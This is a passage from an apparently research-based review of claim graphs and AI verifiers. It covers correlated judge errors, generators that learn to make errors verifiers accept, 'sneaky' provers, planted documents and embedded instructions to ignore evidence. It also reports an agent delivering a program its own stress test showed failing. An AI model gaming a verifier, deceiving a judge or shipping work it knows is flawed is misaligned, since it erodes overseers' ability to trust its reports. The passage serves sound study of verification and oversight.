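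The pattern holds for much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

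effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three judges the formula gives 1.4. It measures how much independent information their votes contain, not how often the majority is right.

Models from different companies were no more independent than models from one company. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But small models make more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, at 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% of the time against 68.0%.

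In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This is closer to a claim-graph verifier's job than choosing the better of two responses, because it resembles the third citation check, whether a passage supports a claim. On the main set of 1,000 items, the majority was right 72% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of those.

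The correct answer in this test is whatever most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed about many items, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong one time in eleven, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent voters would be almost certainly right. The panel also did no better than its best single member, except for a negligible lead of 0.2 percentage points on this set.

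Some evidence supports choosing a verifier from a different model family than the generator. Lu and colleagues tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters and found the largest gains when the solver and verifier came from different families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

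Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage may be smaller among the strongest models, where coming from different companies is weak evidence of independence. They recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples (about 100 in their tests). But the average correlation can still mislead. In one of their simulations, it fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while the majority's verdicts became less reliable, because the shared errors were concentrated in a subgroup of the judges.

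### Verifiers that prefer a convincing error

All these measurements concern ordinary mistakes rather than deception. A generator that learns from the verifier's verdicts may come to make errors that the verifier can't detect. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting only an agent's stated reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, made AI judges accept more failed runs. Warnings and detailed marking criteria only partly prevented this.

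*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how training can produce the same result without anyone intending it. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training rewarded the answers the model accepted. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but still got only about 20% right, so at least 78% of the answers it accepted were wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, this inflation disappeared.

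Accuracy was so low because the model had to answer without working through the problem. With reasoning allowed, accuracy started at about 84% and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest for questions near the limit of what the generator can do.

Models that had played no part in the training also accepted the new errors more often. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to agree accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, averaged over three runs. When Zhou trained the generator against this panel, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen model outside the panel then accepted 85%.

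Selecting outputs with a fallible verifier can widen the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate, even without training. In a test on programming problems, a small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and then selected the ones it judged correct. This selection raised the gap between the model's acceptance rate and the true pass rate to 59 percentage points, from 20 when taking a single program. The selected programs were hardly better, passing the hidden tests 29% of the time instead of 27%.

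Zhou also found that the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was given, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the given answer throughout. The judge could solve these problems, but seeing an answer first apparently made it more likely to agree.

Answering first should work because, if the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. That can't happen more often than the judge is wrong, which was 7% of the time for this judge. Answering first therefore requires a judge that can do the task. On the programming problems, it helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one worse, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

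It also requires a short answer that a program can compare, and many claims don't have one. But a claim graph could use a version of the method for C3. Before showing the verifier the claim, the system could give it the article and prompt it to state what happened to the company's prices. A verifier that had just written "list prices rose 8%" would be more likely to detect that C3 omits the word "list". This seems worth testing on citations, where a lenient reading is the main risk.

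### Agent-as-a-Verifier in practice

Sun and colleagues rely less on a model's opinion. In their system, models propose and run the checks, and a program computes the status from the results. Their first experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. For each task, the verifier had to choose the best of five recorded runs. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because every run had passed the benchmark's own tests in 50 tasks and none had in the other 3.

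Their system chose correctly on 30 of the 36 tasks. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores each run by reading its transcript, chose correctly on 24 with the same underlying model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and on about 28 in its best published set-up, which uses a DeepSeek model. The six-task lead with the same model is encouraging, but the two-task lead over the best set-up could easily be luck. A tie for first place also counts as a correct choice if any of the tied runs passed, which favours a method that gives several runs the same rank.

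The scoring system gave 139 of its 180 scores between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, so tiny differences often decided the winner. Sun and colleagues' verifier could also run programs and inspect files in a reconstruction of the final state, while the scoring system saw only text. The comparison therefore supports giving a verifier tools, but doesn't show how much the claim graph contributed.

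In the second experiment, the verifier worked alongside an agent. The agent submitted claims as it went, and the verifier returned any counterexample it found. The same agent attempted each task once with the verifier and once without:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier | Only with | Only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
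| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

The difference in any single row could be due to chance. Across all the rows, 30 tasks succeeded only with the verifier and 9 only without it. A split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times if the verifier made no difference. But the agent with the verifier also ran for much longer, and on two of the benchmarks the system made it continue if it tried to stop without a certificate. Some of the gain may come from this extra work, and a comparison with equal computing time would show whether it does.

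On one FrontierMath problem, the agent first gave the same wrong answer with and without the verifier. The answer differed from the correct number by less than 10⁻¹⁵, too little for ordinary numerical calculation to detect. The verifier showed algebraically that it was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

### A flawed solution that the benchmark passed

The verifier also found a fault that the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds the dominant eigenvalue λ of a matrix A, up to 10 × 10 in size, and an eigenvector v satisfying Av = λv to within a small tolerance. For a 2 × 2 matrix with top row a, b, the agent's program usually computed v as (b, λ − a). The formula is algebraically correct, but computers store numbers to limited precision.

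After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one where a was about −5.4 × 10²³ and λ differed from it by less than one. The computer stored both as the same number, so λ − a came out as zero and the equation failed. The benchmark had checked the program's answers on only one matrix of each size, with entries of ordinary magnitude. Its speed test used 100 more of each size but discarded the answers.

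Sun and colleagues call this "reward hacking", which seems too strong a term for a rounding error on an extreme input. But the agent's own stress test had shown a similar failure, and the agent delivered the program anyway.

This result also shows why a refutation can be better evidence than a pass. Anyone can run the program on that matrix and see it fail, without trusting the verifier that found the matrix. When the verifier finds no fault, a reader has to trust that it interpreted the task correctly and looked in the right places.

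### Which errors a stronger model repaired

The verifier's six wrong choices had three causes, with two tasks each:

- It verified a failed run after checking it against something the agent itself had produced.
- It refuted the only successful run because it read one requirement too literally.
- It couldn't run the decisive check, for example because that required an image-processing model that wasn't available.

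Sun and colleagues then replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on selected tasks where they already knew that Luna had erred. They describe four cases:

| Luna's error | Terra's result |
|---|---|
| Verified a wrong search result because it agreed with the agent's own calculation | Marked it partial |
| Refuted a correct search result because no log entry printed a software version number | Verified it |
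| Verified a database recovery by comparing it with the agent's own repaired database | Same error |
| Refuted a correct video program for importing a Python module that the task hadn't named | Same error |

Terra was better at finding and weighing evidence, but it didn't reliably check where the standard of comparison came from. These cases were hand-picked, so we can't estimate either model's error rate from them.

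The database case is the most worrying for a claim graph. Suppose an agent tidies the company's ledger, accidentally deletes some refunds, and saves the result. A verifier that recalculates revenue from the tidied file will confirm the agent's wrong figure. The system requires evidence from the delivered work, not just the log, for some conditions, but that doesn't help because the delivered work contains the error. The stricter rule suggested earlier for VeriGraph would also help here, because it requires every value to trace back to a file the agent did not write.

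The video case is less clear. The task permitted three modules, and the agent's program also imported `sys`, which comes with Python. The benchmark passed the program, and its verdicts are the experiment's standard of correctness. But the eigenvalue task shows that the benchmark can be wrong, so a few of the objections counted as verifier errors may be fair.

Choosing the best of five runs is also easier than vouching for one, because the verifier only has to rank good runs above bad ones. The reader of a claim graph needs to know how often a claim marked "verified" is false, and a count of correct choices doesn't provide that.

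### Training a model to write checkable arguments

Another approach is to change the generator so that its arguments are easier to check. In a *prover–verifier game*, two models train against each other. The prover writes solutions, sometimes with the aim of getting a wrong answer accepted, and a weaker verifier learns to tell right from wrong. As the verifier improves, convincing it of a wrong answer should become harder, and the prover should learn to write arguments that a weak verifier can follow. The aim is to have two properties:

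- **Completeness:** the verifier accepts the prover's argument whenever its answer is correct.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every argument for a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

A claim graph needs the second property because it covers arguments designed to deceive. But training a model for both correctness and clarity can make it less accurate, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment on school mathematics in which a model trained for both reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct.

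Kim and Lee avoid this problem by dividing the work between two models. They train one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. The other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. In its honest role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its "sneaky" role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one, which gives the verifier practice at catching deception.

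On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A model trained in the ordinary game was right only 22.3% of the time, but Kim and Lee say this may be partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

The translator preserves accuracy almost by design, because it is rewarded only if it repeats the solver's answer. It is less certain that the arguments became easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find arguments that fooled the verifier, which suggests that the verifier had improved. The honest translations also became shorter and better organised. However, all the models were small, and no human readers tested whether the translations were easier to follow.

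Kim and Lee prove that when neither side can improve its position, the translator keeps the solver's answer and the game is both complete and sound. But the proof assumes the existence of a verifier that classifies every argument correctly. If such a verifier were available, there would be no need to rely on a fallible one. The theorem describes the goal of training, which a real verifier may fall well short of.

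The translator can also write an argument unrelated to how the solver found its answer. This hardly matters for a mathematical claim if the new argument is valid, but for a claim such as C5 it could hide that the solver relied on a bad source. The only test of faithfulness is whether the final answers match.

### A test with adversarial claims

The dispute depends on how often a verifier accepts false claims that a generator has chosen because they are likely to pass. Zhou's experiment comes closest to measuring this, but it used small models and mostly school mathematics. Sun and colleagues want future tests of their system to include adversarially chosen failures and suggest adding independent reviewers to the system.

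A suitable test would start with claims that people have already shown to be true or false, using evidence the verifiers can also see. The generator would get a fixed number of attempts to make each false claim pass one verifier, by rewording the claim or choosing different evidence. The organisers would then give the false claims that passed to verifiers from other model families, whose verdicts the generator had never seen. They would mix in true claims so that a verifier couldn't do well by rejecting everything.

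For each verifier, the organisers would report the share of true claims and the share of false claims it accepted. They would also report how many false claims every verifier accepted, compared with the number expected if their errors were independent. An answer-first version of each verifier should also take part, since that is the most promising remedy so far.

If a fifth of the claims are false and a verifier accepts 95% of the true ones, it can accept at most about 3.8% of the false ones to keep false claims to 1% of those it verifies. If verifiers met this standard even against a generator trained to fool them, a model's verdict would be enough to mark a claim "verified". But if training the generator to fool one verifier also raised the error rates of the others, adding more verifiers would give little protection. Claims that rest only on a model's verdict should then have a separate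 status, shown with the verifier's measured error rate.

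## What a fully checked graph can leave out

Even a perfect verifier checks only the claims it receives. Suppose every translation is faithful, every verdict is correct, and all five claims in the revenue report have the status "verified". Supporters of claim graphs would say that a reader can then rely on the report. Critics reply that these checks reveal little about the report as a whole, because a writer can mislead by choosing which true statements to include, an accurate citation can lead to a false document, and experts can't put everything they know into separate claims.

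### A missing sixth claim

Suppose the company launched a new product in July, which brought in $9.0 million in the third quarter (C6). Revenue from existing products therefore rose from $100.0 million to $103.3 million, or 3.3%. With prices up 8%, the company sold about 4.4% less of them. The launch added 9.0 points of growth and the price rise at most 8.0, so the price rise was not the largest source of growth, contrary to what C5 implies. C1, C2 and C3 are still true, and the calculation in C4 still gives 4.0%.

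If the graph omits C6, checking C5 against its own evidence can't reveal the problem. The verifier receives the same claim, premises and evidence whether or not the launch took place, so it has no grounds for a different verdict. Checking the whole graph doesn't help either, because an agent could write the same five claims about a company that had launched nothing. Telling the two companies apart requires information from outside the graph.

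This doesn't matter for a formal proof, because if C2 follows from C1, no new fact can change that. But C5 rests on an ordinary argument, which a new fact can defeat even if the premises remain true. As with list prices, a supporter of formal proof could reply that a proof of C5 would need a further premise, here that nothing else raised revenue, which would appear in the graph as unverified. That is a good answer for C5, but the agent could also stop at C4. Most readers would then infer C5 themselves, and no claim in the graph would need the missing premise.

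Measured error rates don't account for omissions either. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee covers the false claims that remain in an answer, but not the true claims that the answer omits.

Recorded computation can also hide selective reporting. If an agent tests 20 unrelated explanations that are all wrong, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the agent reported only that result, its computation would still replay correctly. VeriGraph removes nodes that the final claims don't depend on, so the other tests would disappear from the graph, although a reader could still find them in the saved code.

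### Four measures of auditability

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures of how well a reader can audit an AI research report. Its graph links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link has a type: supports, contradicts, refines or prerequisite.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | The share of claims with a complete path back to sources |
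| Provenance soundness | The share of citations where the source supports the claim more strongly than a set threshold |
| Contradiction transparency | The share of conflicts between retrieved sources that the system detects and reports |
| Audit effort | The average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given the claim, its path and its sources |

Rasheed and colleagues apply these measures only to an invented example, in which a system answers a question from four sources and makes three claims. The version with hidden reasoning scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, while the version with recorded reasoning scores 1 on all three. They give no scores for a real system, and no figure for audit effort even in the example. They also define contradiction transparency using conflicts between two sources, but in the example they count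 conflicts between a source and a claim, so anyone who wants to use the measure must first decide which to count.

Contradiction transparency comes closest to detecting omissions, but it covers only the sources that the agent retrieved. An agent that stops searching early may score higher because it has fewer conflicts to report. In the revenue example, the launch announcement undermines the step from the ledger and the news article to C5, but finding it wouldn't affect the score because it contradicts neither source.

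A report can also score better on audit effort by leaving something out. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that software could estimate audit effort by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path. By that count, leaving out the launch makes the report easier to audit, so a low count is a good sign only if the report is complete.

### How often research agents leave out the other side

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put leading questions on debated subjects to AI search tools and deep-research agents. A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral towards the view the question implied. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side. One-sided answers made up 54.7% of those from GPT-5's deep-research mode, 63.1% from YouChat's and 94.8% from Copilot's.

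The standard is lenient because a single contrary sentence is enough to pass. It is also harsh on questions whose well-supported answer needs no opposing statement. The systems are at least a year old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

Early search results can make a report one-sided by influencing what an agent searches for next, what it reads and when it stops. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) measured this effect using a fixed pool of documents for each question, with each document scored from −1 to 1 for which side it supported and how strongly. In the main test, two open models searched 3,169 studies for evidence on 200 questions from systematic reviews. The average score of the studies they read differed by 0.24 depending on whether supporting or opposing studies came first, although the pool was the same. A report based on either search could still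 cite every study correctly.

Xiao and colleagues also estimate what the whole pool supports from the few documents that an agent reads. They first predict a score for every document, then correct the average prediction using the errors on the documents the agent opened:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × sum over rounds t of (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N pₜ sₜ)

Here m̄ is the average prediction for the N documents in the pool, and K is the maximum number of search rounds. For the document opened in round t, Yₜ is the actual score, mₜ the predicted score and pₜ the probability that the agent would choose it. sₜ is the probability that the search would last until round t. Dividing by these probabilities gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to reach. The estimate is right on average if the system records the true probabilities and the agent had some chance of opening every document in every round.

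A version that shrinks large corrections reduced the effect of document order from 0.24 to 0.15 and the average error from 0.174 to 0.158. On a public research agent, the reductions were much larger, at 87% and 60%. If the agent can't reach some share of the pool, the method gives a range instead of a single number. The range is 0.2 wide if a tenth of the documents are out of reach. That seems a good way to report possible omissions, but someone has to assemble the pool first, and the method can't correct for the absence of documents nobody thought to include, such as product announcements.

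Expert reviews offer another standard of completeness. *ReportBench* (2025) tested research agents on writing academic surveys. OpenAI's Deep Research had a recall of only 3.3% of the experts' references, even though 79% of its cited statements matched their sources. Its reports averaged about ten references, too few to cover the reference list of a long survey.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which systematically combine the studies on a medical question. For three deep-research agents, between 55% and 75% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. These figures measure conflict with the wider evidence rather than omission, but a reader who checked only the agent's own citations could miss that conflict.

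### Planted documents

A wider search may also find more false documents, including some planted for AI systems to read. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI verifiers cope with planted documents. It used 638 claims on subjects such as politics, medicine and history, each with a human-confirmed label of true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. Each verifier received three documents per claim, and the researchers replaced none, one, two or all three with planted ones.

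They tried four kinds of planted document. The most damaging on average started as a real article, in which a program changed decisive details such as names, amounts or dates. The table shows the percentage of claims that GPT-5.4 labelled exactly right under this attack, using four methods:

| Method | No planted documents | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a single judgment | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
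| Split the claim into facts and check each | 49.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| Argue both sides, then judge | 51.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Assess the evidence in several stages | 53.9 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 6.3 |

The low scores in the first column are partly due to the fine distinctions between labels. With partial credit for near misses, the four methods scored between 77% and 85% on clean documents. Many of the errors under attack were also near misses. With one planted document, the method that argues both sides still scored 61% with partial credit. Each planted document replaced a genuine one, so some of the drop in scores may come from missing evidence rather than deception.

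Even so, altering one document in three seriously reduced accuracy. Splitting claims into facts, the method most like a claim graph, did worse than a single judgment, also with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An altered article can also pass a citation check, because it exists and contains the quoted passage. Success against one kind of attack didn't carry over to another. The method with several stages got 42.8% right when all three documents contained instructions to ignore other evidence, but only 6.3% when all three were altered articles.

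Deep-research agents have the same weakness. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, generated 5,933 misleading documents and tested three agents, including Gemini Deep Research. Defences before and after the research reduced how often agents adopted false conclusions but didn't eliminate the problem. *DRNoise* (2026) added a single plausible false document and left the true records available. Once the agents had found a direct answer, they did not consistently check the records.

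One planted document can do more harm when several claims rely on it. Suppose the article behind C3 is a fake that reports the 8% price rise and a rise in volume of about 4%, and quotes an analyst who attributes the growth to prices. An agent could cite it for C3, C4 and C5. Each claim would then have a passing citation in the graph, and C5 would seem to have two supported premises as well as its own source. If each source had a 10% chance of being false, three independent sources would all be false one time in 1,000, but a single document cited for all three claims would be false one time in ten.

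The graph in *GPE* makes such reuse easier to see by merging evidence with the same address and grouping it by publisher. It links the 638 claims to 11,313 pieces of evidence from 4,120 publishers. Wang and colleagues offer these links for future research and don't test whether they help a verifier. Merging by address would miss a reworded copy on another website, so software would also have to compare the contents.

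### Limits to legibility

Some knowledge may not fit into a claim graph. *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), an essay on writing so that others can check the reasoning, argued that readers can often say simply what is wrong with a clear mistake but have nothing to engage with in an unclear statement. Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Limits to Legibility*, agreed that society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, but warned that demanding it has drawbacks.

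Kulveit's main example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo searches through possible sequences of moves, which a person can follow. But it judges the resulting positions with a neural network trained on a huge number of games, and nobody can easily trace a judgment back to particular games. He thinks that much of human expertise is similarly trained intuition, and that the arguments people give may come after the judgment.

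Demanding an argument can make people invent one. In one of Kulveit's dialogues, someone feels that a productivity system won't help a particular person. Asked why, he cites weak studies he saw on Twitter, then gives up his view when the other speaker criticises them. The studies were never his real reason, so he may have abandoned a good judgment because he defended it badly. In Kulveit's preferred version, the first speaker admits he can't fully explain the feeling, but says it probably comes from experience with about a hundred people and that similar feelings have proved right more than half the time.

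A generator that must attach evidence to every claim may, like Kim and Lee's translator, write an argument for C5 that has nothing to do with how it reached C5. It may also drop a sound judgment because it can't find a document to cite.

In the discussion of *Limits to Legibility* on the forum LessWrong, the most useful reply came from a commenter who pointed out that Go masters trained their intuition by winning and losing many games, and that anyone can check their record. Intuitions about AI safety have no comparable record, so arguments and testable predictions are among the few ways to check them. A defender of the post answered that people can look at an expert's past research and arguments instead. But past arguments may show skill at arguing rather than good judgment about the future.

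Another commenter worried about people who appeal to their track record when their reasoning is unclear, and to their reasoning when their track record is poor. A claim graph could make this harder by storing both. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called ofer added that a desire for status or power may influence people's intuitions without their noticing, in which case pressure to justify high-stakes decisions would be useful. The same pressure would be useful for AI generators, since training may have rewarded them for answers that merely please a judge.

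Kulveit's preferred answer resembles the argument for calibrated probability. A graph could store an unexplained judgment as a claim, along with the experience behind it and how often similar judgments proved right. This keeps expert knowledge that would go unverified under the other three views, but gives a reader who disagrees no reasoning to examine. It also works only where someone has counted the results, and being right "more than half" the time would be a weak record for most purposes.

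### What defenders can recover

Defenders of claim graphs have a better answer to omission than to unexplained judgment. Someone other than the generator can write a list of required claims before the work begins. For a report on revenue growth, the list might require claims about prices, volume, new products, acquisitions and discounts. The revenue graph covers two of these five, so its completeness is 40%, even though all its claims have evidence. Someone who saw that new products were missing would then look for the July launch. EviGraph similarly requires evidence for every critical condition before it recommends a service. However, a list can't reveal a cause of growth that nobody thought to include.

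An agent can also search for evidence against its own conclusions. When Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, their software searched separately for support and refutation, and looked for counter-evidence when the results were one-sided. A search for other reasons why the company's revenue grew might well find the launch. If it found nothing, the graph could record the queries and the date, so that readers could tell an unsuccessful search from no search. But searching can't find unpublished facts, and attackers can plant false refutations. One altered document sharply reduced the accuracy of the method that argues both sides.

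A challenge link, like those in micropublications, can record contrary evidence once someone finds it. Rasheed and colleagues propose that such links trigger another search, a revision or a review by a person. If the software saves the link before the generator writes the report, the generator can't find a problem and then leave it out. The link doesn't help with evidence that nobody found. It also has to point to the part of the argument that the evidence challenges. C6 contradicts neither C3 nor C4, so it should challenge the step from C3 and C4 to C5, but a graph that stores only claims has no node for that step.

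## Whether readers judge better, and at what cost

A graph could give every step of an argument its own node, so C6 would have somewhere to attach. But someone has to build that graph, and readers have to use it. Supporters say attached evidence makes checking easy enough that people will do it. Critics say most readers will see "verified", take it to mean "true" and look no further. If so, a graph could leave them worse off than ordinary prose, which doesn't label claims as verified.

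### Blueprints for research

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the effort of writing a paper used to filter out some bad work. AI has removed much of that effort, but checking a paper is still hard. The author knows which evidence supports which claim, but the prose obscures some of this, so every reviewer has to work it out again. Ma proposes that the author record the argument once, in a *blueprint* published alongside the paper, so that many people could each check a small part.

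The prototype adapts mathematicians' Lean blueprints to fields where no program can check a proof. Its nodes include claims, evidence, assumptions and open questions, and its links include "supports" and "contradicts". When premises support a conclusion only together, a *synthesis* node holds the combined argument, so the step from C3 and C4 to C5 could have its own node. Reviewers object to a claim by attaching a *risk* node. The author can answer the objection, or accept it and change the claim's status. About a dozen automatic rules flag suspicious patterns, such as a claim marked "supported" that has no support.

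A status in a blueprint records the author's current position, not the result of a check. Ma acknowledges that someone could generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, and calls the reduction in reviewers' work a hypothesis that nobody has fully tested. The paper includes part of its own blueprint as an illustration but reports no experiment with readers.

Ma also expects AI agents to do much of the work of building blueprints. That would help with adoption, but a careless author could then produce a blueprint with almost no effort, so blueprints would not restore the old filter. The case for them then depends on whether they help readers find errors.

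### Citations raise trust

The best experiments on attached evidence test ordinary citations rather than claim graphs. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were random links taken from other participants' questions.

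Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for age, education and other traits, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but a gain of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the differences look more certain than they are.

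Participants checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address. Answers with random citations that participants checked got an average trust rating of 7.55, not significantly different from answers with no citations. Checking was associated with lower trust in general, but this doesn't show that it reduced trust, because people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

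Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment in which 4,927 people in the United States rated AI answers to nine search queries on a 7-point scale. References raised trust by 0.09 points. Replacing one reference with a broken or irrelevant link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. References also made people spend about six seconds longer on each answer, but Li and Aral found no sign that people used the extra time to notice bad links. The experiment did not test answers in which every reference was bad.

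These effects on trust are small, and neither experiment measured whether people could tell true answers from false ones. But the results suggest that readers trust an answer somewhat more when it has a citation, even if they don't check the citation.

### Few readers open the sources

Outside experiments, people check even less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used panel data on real searches and found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, led to a click on a cited source. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for query type. However, many searches are trivial, and someone reading a report before making a decision would presumably check more.

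Displaying sources better may change how people read them but not how they use them. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with help from an AI system that showed its sources in one of four ways. The display affected how people read, but essays in all four groups averaged between 5.4 and 5.5 citations.

### Displays that help readers find errors

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a graph. It gave 125 university students ten solutions to school mathematics problems and asked whether each was right and, if not, where the error was. Some students saw plain text, and others saw an interactive version that used highlighted text, program-like code, or a graph linking the quantities in the solution.

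| Measure | Plain text | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty steps located | 66.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

The difference in time was not significant, nor were the differences in accuracy between the graph and the other two interactive versions. All three had a problem summary and colour coding, so the graph itself may not explain the gain.

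The first row of the table is weak evidence, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Locating the faulty step is a better test, and students did much better at it with the graph than with plain text. However, Zhou and colleagues print the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying error. Someone should recompute the results from the data. The graphs had no sources or "verified" marks, so the experiment supports showing the structure of an argument, but not labelling its claims.

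Passages from a source seem to help readers more than a model's explanation does. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking an AI answer: the full source document, passages that a search program picked from it, and an explanation by a language model. People checked answers faster with passages or explanations than with the full document. But explanations also made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. For complex questions, the full document may still give the best accuracy. For C3, a graph should therefore show the newspaper's sentence about list prices before any model's explanation of why it supports the claim.

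Better models may not solve this problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven models on five benchmarks. Larger and further-trained models gave more accurate answers, but their justifications were no better at helping raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Expressing calibrated confidence didn't help either, but adding relevant outside information did. Most of the raters were language models, though a small study with people had similar results.

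A list of possible errors can also help. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), at most three of ten experts mentioned any particular type of invented content when they reviewed AI answers without guidance. With a list of error types, five of them found false citation details. Some of that gain may come from looking at the answers a second time. A claim graph could easily show such a list next to each claim.

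### What marks do to the rest of the text

In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers, some with highlights that linked facts in the answer to facts in the question. The highlights saved time but tended to make students too ready to believe that an answer was right. This resembles what critics predicted about "verified" marks, although these highlights only show where a fact came from.

Marking doubtful passages may lead some readers to dismiss the answer instead of focusing on its weak claims. In Li and Aral's experiment, colours that showed the model's confidence lowered trust by 0.16 points, and people spent five seconds less on each answer.

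Marks may also affect how people read unmarked content. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for highlighting uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the rest, but it does not measure this effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) provides some evidence from labels on AI-generated images. When some posts had labels, people were more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled AI images and less likely to believe true claims with labelled ones.

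An "AI-generated" label is a warning, while "verified" is an endorsement, so it could have the opposite effect on unmarked claims. Readers might distrust a true claim because it has no mark, which would put C5 and other claims that are hard to check at a disadvantage. Critics worry most that readers will miss errors in claims marked "verified". The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments put "verified" on a false claim and measured how many readers caught the error.

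### What the checks cost

Attached evidence ranges from almost free to much more expensive than the work it supports:

| Work | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Checking a safety proof (Necula and Lee) | About 1 to 2 milliseconds, after 5 to 10 seconds to find it |
| Recording evidence for every check on a building model (Fierro) | 1.5 to 2.1 times the time of plain validation |
| Scoring an agent's runs from their transcripts (LLM-as-a-Verifier) | About five comparisons per task, at a few seconds each |
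| Certifying one finished run (Sun and colleagues) | Tens of minutes, for a run that took about 3 minutes and cost $0.02 |
| Running an agent with the verifier attached (Sun and colleagues) | About 10 times the usual running time |
| A student checking a short solution (Zhou and colleagues) | About 1 minute |

These figures come from different tasks and machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful. When AI models have to devise and run the checks, as in Sun and colleagues' system, checking takes far longer than generating the work.

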